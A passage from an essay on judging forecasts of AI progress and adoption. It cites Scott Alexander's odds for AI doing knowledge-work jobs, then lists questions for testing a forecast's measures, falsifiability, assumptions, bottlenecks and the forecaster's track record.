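People can also disagree about how quickly an existing technology will spread. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He separately gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to. Adding the two medians gives a rough date of 2044. Someone who accepted his date for capability but expected adoption to take thirty years would say 2064.

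### Questions to put to a forecast

- What is the forecaster counting? "AI progress", for example, could mean test scores, the cost of running a system or the speed of research, and these can grow at very different rates. It also helps to ask whether anyone outside the AI companies can measure it.
- What observation would show that the forecast was wrong? A forecaster who predicts "transformative" change by 2035 should say now what the world would look like in 2035 without it.
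- What does the date depend on? Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, but they also urge companies to pause or slow down. If companies follow the advice, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.
- Does the argument switch from one quantity to another? In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it switches from research effort to technological progress, so evidence that AI research effort is growing fast supports only the part before the switch.
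- How much of the work can't speed up, and why? If the forecaster expects technology to advance tenfold, the answer has to be less than 10 percent. "AI will find a way" is not an estimate, and neither is a list of obstacles without any indication of how long they take.
- What kind of acceleration does the forecaster expect? A rising growth rate is not enough to justify a date for a singularity, as Ord shows, so the forecaster should also say how long each round of improvement takes and how short it could become.
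- How have the forecaster's earlier predictions of the same quantity turned out? Kurzweil's record on the price of computing tells us little about his judgement of what machines can do, and an accurate forecast of AI test scores is weak evidence that the same person can predict economic growth.
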